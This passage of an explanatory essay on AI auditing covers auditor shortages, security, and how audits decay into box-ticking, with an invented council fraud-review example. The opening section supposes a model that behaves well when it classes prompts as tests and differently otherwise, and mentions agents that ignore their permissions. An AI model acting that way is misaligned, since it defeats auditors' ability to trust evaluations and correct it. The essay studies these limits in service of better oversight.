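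A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but an auditor can't assume that it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect this.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. If the tests resemble real use, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves no more than about 0.3 per cent of the time. Now suppose the model classed 960 of the 1,000 as likely tests. If it behaves differently when it does so, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time, and the upper limit rises to about 7 per cent. The auditor must also be able to identify those 40. An auditor can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but that reasoning may not show every case in which the model classed a prompt as a likely test.

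Auditors could address this by making the tests more realistic, studying the model's internal workings, or examining logs of its real use, but running more tests of the same kind won't fix it. Logs are less useful for rare disasters, because the auditor wants to find the problem before a disaster happens. But auditors can find smaller warning signs in them, such as an agent that regularly ignores its permissions.

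### Too few auditors, no agreed limits and more people with secrets

The first practical objection is that too few people can do the work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills involved, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". The Massachusetts bill would be especially demanding. If it covered six developers with one model each, they would need six compliance audits and about 18 risk evaluations a year. Evaluators also recruit from the same small pool as the developers.

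MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois's 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Jacobs's planned federal bill would have the government do some of the work in the meantime. Mixed teams would also spare scarce technical experts from checking release procedures. Together, these make the shortage of experts look manageable for a yearly compliance audit, but less so for evaluations every four months.

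Another objection is that nobody has agreed on what an auditor should count as too dangerous. Developers choose their own thresholds in Illinois, and their systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko (2026) observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. An auditor can still establish facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether managers released a model against its own rules. Outsiders can also compare published thresholds. If five developers add safeguards at a score of 30 per cent on a test and the sixth waits until 60, the sixth will have to explain why. Frequent retesting would help auditors keep up with changes to the systems. Desai describes a new service for AI agents, backed by the American accountants' institute, that repeats its technical tests every quarter.

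Security is the hardest objection to dismiss, because every auditor with deep access is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. Illinois lets developers lower that risk by restricting how auditors work, but an auditor who can't copy documents or take notes will struggle to defend a harsh finding if the developer disputes it, and an inspector who later rechecks a lenient finding may find nothing in the auditor's files. The Act makes the developer keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the evidence behind it. A locked archive on the developer's premises, which the developer could not alter and a state inspector could open, would preserve the evidence and protect the secrets.

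## When does an audit become a box-ticking exercise?

An audit firm with full access and qualified staff can still produce a report that changes nothing. Critics call this box-ticking. The broader term is formalism, which means meeting the form of a requirement, such as by completing a checklist, without doing the review behind it. Research on accountancy and on discrimination law suggests that formalism can develop even when everyone is honest and doing their job as instructed.

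### Organisations that learn to be auditable

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. Organisations responded by formalising their work so that it could be audited. Power argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on an organisation, often with harmful side effects. According to the London School of Economics, where Power did this work, organisations introduced numerical performance measures to make themselves "auditable" and "inspectable", and those measures then changed how they worked.

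An engineer who spends a day talking to people who complained about a product may learn a lot but leave no record, while a colleague who fills in a fairness template leaves a document an auditor can count. If the auditor praises the templates, the company will probably fill in more of them next year and hold fewer conversations.

Power's critics wanted to know how these effects persist. Power (2024) answers in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* with a theory about the audit trail, the records that let someone check a piece of work later. In his theory, keeping these records shapes an organisation, which would help explain why people keep producing paperwork they complain about.

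The theory fits AI companies only partly. Some audit clients couldn't list the models they used, and they would benefit from becoming easier to audit. The risk of box-ticking comes later, when the records exist and managers reward people for completing them.

### When judges accept the procedure

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what American employers did after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but gave little guidance on how employers could show they had complied. Employers adopted grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies.

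*When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that employers' anti-discrimination procedures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and eventually in court, where judges increasingly treated a procedure's existence as a sign that the employer didn't discriminate. The employers that the law was supposed to control had helped define what obeying it meant, which Edelman and colleagues call "legal endogeneity".

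In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found that employers were much more likely to win discrimination cases when judges relied uncritically on company procedures, such as grievance procedures. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, since a company with a good grievance procedure may also discriminate less. A statistical analysis of court opinions can't fully separate this explanation from the effect of the judges' uncritical reliance.

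A symbolic procedure can still have an effect. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on the subject, asks when such procedures might be effective. A grievance procedure, for example, can get someone their job back if the person running it has the power to overrule a manager.

The same could happen to AI audits, since California's SB 813 treats them as relevant evidence in lawsuits. A judge who cannot examine the software may be tempted to look no further than the words "independently verified".

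### How a duty turns into a form

In an invented example, a council uses software to flag housing benefit claims that may be fraudulent. The software raises 12,000 flags a year, and the rules require "meaningful human review" of each one before the council suspends a payment.

1. Nobody can test "meaningful" as it stands, so the council's lawyers turn it into a form with four boxes for the reviewer's name, the date, the reason for the decision and a supervisor's initials.
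2. Managers want to know how the reviewers are doing. The only figure they have is the share of forms with all four boxes filled, so they set a target of 100 per cent.
3. Reviewers fall behind because writing out reasons is slow. The IT department adds a menu of standard reasons, and later makes the commonest one, "evidence supports flag", the default.
4. An auditor asks for proof of human review, and the council exports 12,000 completed forms.
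5. A claimant complains to a tribunal. The tribunal sees the forms and the clean audit, and concludes that a person considered the case.

An audit can become a box-ticking exercise even when each step is fairly reasonable and nobody has forged anything. A written reason used to come from thinking about a claim, but software now supplies one whether or not anyone has thought about it.

Something similar happens with technical tools. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) cite research showing that developers sometimes alter their systems to suit the metrics in a fairness toolkit, even when those metrics don't apply.

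Organisational researchers call it "decoupling" when policies, daily practice and results don't match. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds. Staff may ignore the policy, or they may follow it with little effect on the outcome it was meant to improve. The council has the second problem, which is harder for an auditor to find because every record shows that staff obeyed the rules. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this second kind is most common where results are hard to measure, and they consider AI ethics a good candidate for it.

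Ali and colleagues' 25 interviews, mostly with people who did ethics work at technology companies, suggest that the main causes lie in how the companies were run. Product launches took priority, ethics staff couldn't easily put a number on what they had achieved, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Hostility seemed to matter less, since coworkers were usually friendly and happy to help. Many of the people the researchers contacted refused to talk, often because of confidentiality agreements, so the interviews may well miss some of the worst workplaces.

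Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in similar jobs in the United States. They had little authority over products, and they got changes made by presenting them as regulatory compliance or quality control. This worked for some problems, but concerns that fitted neither description were much harder to act on.

### Audit-washing

In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) argue that audits won't make companies answer for the harm their algorithms cause as long as the word "audit" remains ambiguous and the standards inadequate. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices* summarises their charge that a badly designed audit is at best meaningless and at worst distracts from harm or even excuses it.

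An audit can be shown to be meaningless by showing that its result would have been the same whatever the system did, as with the New York audit that used randomly generated scores. Showing that an audit excuses harm requires evidence that somebody acted differently because of it. For example, a regulator might have moved the company down its inspection list, or a customer might have stopped asking questions. Edelman's court cases are the best evidence that this can happen, but they concern personnel procedures. The claim that AI audits excuse harm is plausible but mostly untested.

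*AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audits by regulators, law firms, campaigners, journalists, academics and consultancies. It found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that success was connected to the audit's design, its methods and the institutions around it. *Gender Shades* was one audit that worked. It named three companies' products, used a test that anyone could understand and attracted enough publicity to embarrass the companies, all of which then released new versions.

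Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Outsider Oversight* after surveying audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. They think audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account, and want policymakers to pay more attention to how the institutions around audits are designed.

### In defence of checklists

Checklists can still be useful. Skilled people forget steps they know, especially when tired or in a hurry, and a checklist is an easy way to catch the omission. It also gives a junior employee a reason to interrupt a senior one. Ethics staff who have no authority over a product may achieve more with a compulsory step before launch than by relying on goodwill.

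Lists also help auditors find gaps. The Australian auditors compared two lists and found that the tax office was missing ethics assessments. A missing form is often better evidence than a completed one, because an organisation that fails to complete the paperwork has probably not done the harder work either.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Most fairness work at these companies depended on individuals who cared about it. The practitioners thought a checklist could make this work a normal part of the job and support people who raised concerns. But they worried that yes-or-no questions would make fairness look like something a team could finish, and wanted prompts for discussion that fitted into their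 existing way of working. The study didn't test whether using a checklist made any product fairer.

Researchers have tested whether checklists make surgery safer. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and count the sponges. Two large studies compared results before and after hospitals introduced surgical checklists: *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014).

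| | Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Urbach and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Eight, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Patients who died | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The death rate fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals, but the fall in Ontario was small enough to be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death in Ontario runs from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, so the checklist may have had some effect there, but not one close to a halving.

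The difference is probably due in part to Ontario's lower starting death rate, which was less than half that of the eight hospitals. Some of those eight were in poor countries and had much more room to improve. Neither study had a control group, so other changes during the study could also have affected the results. In the smaller study, staff also knew that researchers were watching them.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist also differed. The eight hospitals volunteered, and local teams trained the staff. Researchers checked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time, and found that the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent. So staff had changed how they treated patients as well as filling in the checklist. Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using it almost every time. The surgeon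 Lucian Leape argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study, that the result was disappointing most likely because many teams hadn't really used the checklist.

Leape may be right, but nobody observed the Ontario teams closely enough to confirm it. The data would also fit if the teams used the checklist properly but there was little left for it to prevent.

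AI checklists have another weakness. Most items on the surgical checklist require an action that protects the patient, such as giving an antibiotic, whereas "Have you considered fairness?" requires only a yes. A more useful item would be "Run the ranking on last month's applications, write down the selection rates for women and men, and delay the launch if the ratio is below 0.80." Hospitals also count deaths whether or not anyone fills in the checklist, but the council in the example has no separate count of the payments it wrongly suspended.

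### Telling a real review from a formal one

The reader of an audit report can look for four signs of a substantive review:

- The auditee could have failed.
- The auditor ran tests or repeated the auditee's.
- The auditor could widen the scope after finding something unexpected.
- Something changed afterwards, or the report explains why nothing needed to.

The most important feature of an audit is that organisations can fail it. Suppose that 50 of 100 councils have a human review process that doesn't work. A substantive audit might catch 40 of the 50 bad councils and pass 45 of the 50 good ones. Ten of the 55 councils that pass would then be bad, or 18 per cent. A formal audit might pass 47 of the bad councils and 49 of the good ones, so 49 per cent of those that pass would be bad, almost the same as the 50 per cent among all councils.

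Suppose two auditors examine the council's reviews of fraud flags. In the formal version, the auditor reads the policy, interviews the manager, draws 100 of the 12,000 forms at random and finds all 100 complete. The auditor reports that the council "has implemented meaningful human review" and recommends that it keep monitoring the process.

In the substantive version, the council and the auditor agree in advance on what would count as a fail. The auditor invents 40 claimants and gives each one a flag that the claimant's file plainly contradicts. One "undeclared salary", for instance, belongs to someone else with the same name. The auditor mixes these cases into the reviewers' normal work. To pass, reviewers must reject at least 36 of the 40 flags, but they reject only six.

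According to the system's logs, reviewers spent a median of 11 seconds on each case and seldom opened the file. The auditor uses a few days reserved for surprises to call people whose payments had stopped. Several say that the council's letter, which nobody had asked the auditor to look at, didn't explain how to appeal. The council removes the default reason, gives reviewers more time and rewrites the letter. Three months later the auditor returns with 40 new invented claimants, and the reviewers reject 37 of the false flags.

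| Sign | Formal version | Substantive version |
|---|---|---|
| Could the council have failed? | Only if staff had left boxes empty | Yes, and it did |
| Did the auditor run tests? | No, the auditor counted forms | Yes, with 40 invented cases, then 40 more |
| Could the scope grow? | No | Yes, to the letters |
| Did anything change? | No | The form, the time allowed, the letter and the result of the retest |

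Both reports could truthfully describe the forms as complete. The substantive audit also has limits. It retested only 40 cases, so the reviewers' true success rate could be as low as about 80 per cent, and it doesn't show how often the software flags honest people.

A company could fake some of these signs by leaving a couple of trivial faults for the auditor to find, so that the report looks tough and the company looks responsive. A pass isn't a bad sign in itself, because some systems deserve one without any changes. Readers therefore need to know which test the auditor ran and what result counted as a pass, as well as the number of findings.

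An open scope is the sign most likely to cause an argument, because the auditee pays for the extra days. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that only impartial investigators with no constraint on what they examine or how they describe it can uncover the relevant risks and create enough outside pressure to act on them. Companies are unlikely to give a paid auditor that much freedom. A few reserved days provide some of it, and they were enough to find the problem with the council's letter.

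### What would make formalism harder

Surprise re-checks make box-ticking harder, because staff can't prepare evidence for a test they don't know about. In Gujarat, they were part of the package that made pollution auditors more honest. A second firm could add another 40 invented cases to the council's queue in any week. But re-checks need a right answer to compare with, so they would be much less useful for auditing a duty such as "respect human dignity".

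Measuring outcomes helps where somebody can define them. The council should care how many payments it wrongly suspends, and could drop its target for completed forms. But a new target encourages the same behaviour as the old one. If the council counts successful appeals, for example, it can improve the figure by making appeals harder. It would be safer to have caseworkers from another council re-decide a random sample of 200 suspended claims without seeing the original decisions.

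People affected by a system can point out problems that its records leave out, as the claimants did with the letter. Consulting them can easily become another box to tick if a meeting is enough, so they need some power over the audit. They could choose some of the cases the auditor tests, or submit questions the auditor has to answer in the public report. Employees also need protection. Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethical problems took considerable personal risks, especially those from marginalised backgrounds.

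In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology published eight factors that it considers necessary for outside assessment of AI to work. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives New York's law as an example of an audit requirement too narrow to change what employers do.

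Miranda Bogen, one of its authors, used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), she described four practical requirements: measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders when a system fails a check, an obligation to fix problems, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without requirements like these, she said, an evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

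The obligation to fix problems would make the most difference, because neither New York's law nor Illinois's makes a company act on what its auditor finds. It is also the riskiest of the four. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know are notoriously hard to build. If the test is poor, a compulsory fix forces the company to improve its score on that test, as the council's managers did with their four boxes. So the obligation should apply to the harm the auditor found, and the auditor should check the repair with a new test.

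The requirements could also benefit the largest companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the Center warns about capture, in which the industry comes to control its overseers, and about "regulatory moats", rules that keep smaller competitors out. It also notes that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights.

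Edelman's research suggests a simpler remedy, in which courts and regulators stop giving companies credit just for having procedures. A judge considering an audit under SB 813 could ask what the auditor tested and what result would have counted as a failure. If the company can't answer, the judge should give the audit very little weight. Companies would then have a reason to buy audits that let them answer those questions, even without a new law.

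The substantive audit of the council might take several weeks, while the formal one takes an afternoon, and no public body could afford the longer version for every spreadsheet. An afternoon spent checking forms is reasonable for software that schedules meeting rooms, provided the auditor reports it as a check of the forms. Software that can stop someone's rent money needs the longer audit, including the test with the 40 invented claimants.
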